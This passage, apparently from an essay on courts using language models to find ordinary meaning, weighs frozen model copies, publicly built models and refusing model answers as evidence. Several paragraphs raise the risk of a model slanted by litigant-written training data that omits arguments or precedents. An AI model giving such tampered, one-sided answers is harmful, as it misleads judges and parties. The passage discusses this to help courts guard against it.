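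A frozen copy also becomes outdated as the law changes. A model trained in 2026 won't know about a statute passed in 2027 unless the software retrieves it, and even then it may reason from the old law. This is a serious drawback for legal research but matters much less for questions of ordinary meaning. An insurance policy signed in 2022 should mean what its words meant then, and a model frozen before the dispute began can't contain a slant aimed at that dispute. A court could therefore keep an old copy for questions of ordinary meaning and use an updated product for research.

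Building a model with public money would let the court's experts inspect the training data too. Swiss public institutions released one such model, Apertus, in 2025, with its training data and code. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 4.4 million chip-hours, or $11 million at the price above. A national government could afford that, but most courts could not. A public model would still train on web pages that litigants can write. It would also have a public owner, and governments are frequent litigants, so judges would want the judiciary or an independent body to control the project. A court-built system such as New Jersey's may still be built on a commercial model, which would leave the company in control of the weights.

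### Refusing to use models as evidence of meaning

A court could also decide that no model's answer counts as evidence of what a word means. Curl and colleagues favour this approach. Waldon and colleagues also oppose asking a chatbot directly for the meaning of a legal text, but they would let judges use one to look for arguments they had overlooked. A tampered model could leave out one side's best argument, but the parties' lawyers could supply it, and the judge would still have to weigh the arguments the model offered.

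Courts would probably lose little by refusing to use these models. Scher asked GPT-4 Turbo about disputed texts from eight federal appeals, using 100 versions of each question. In four appeals, the model disagreed with the court about whether the text was ambiguous. Eight cases are too few for a reliable rate, and newer models may do better, but these results give judges little reason to rely on AI. Few federal judges in the survey used AI to inform or make decisions anyway.

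The refusal would cover only a small part of what courts do with AI. A slanted model could still leave a precedent out of a research memo or summarise one side's brief poorly. A judge could also ask a model privately what a word means, then cite a dictionary that agrees with the answer. Without a duty to disclose, neither the parties nor an appeals court would know the judge had consulted the model.
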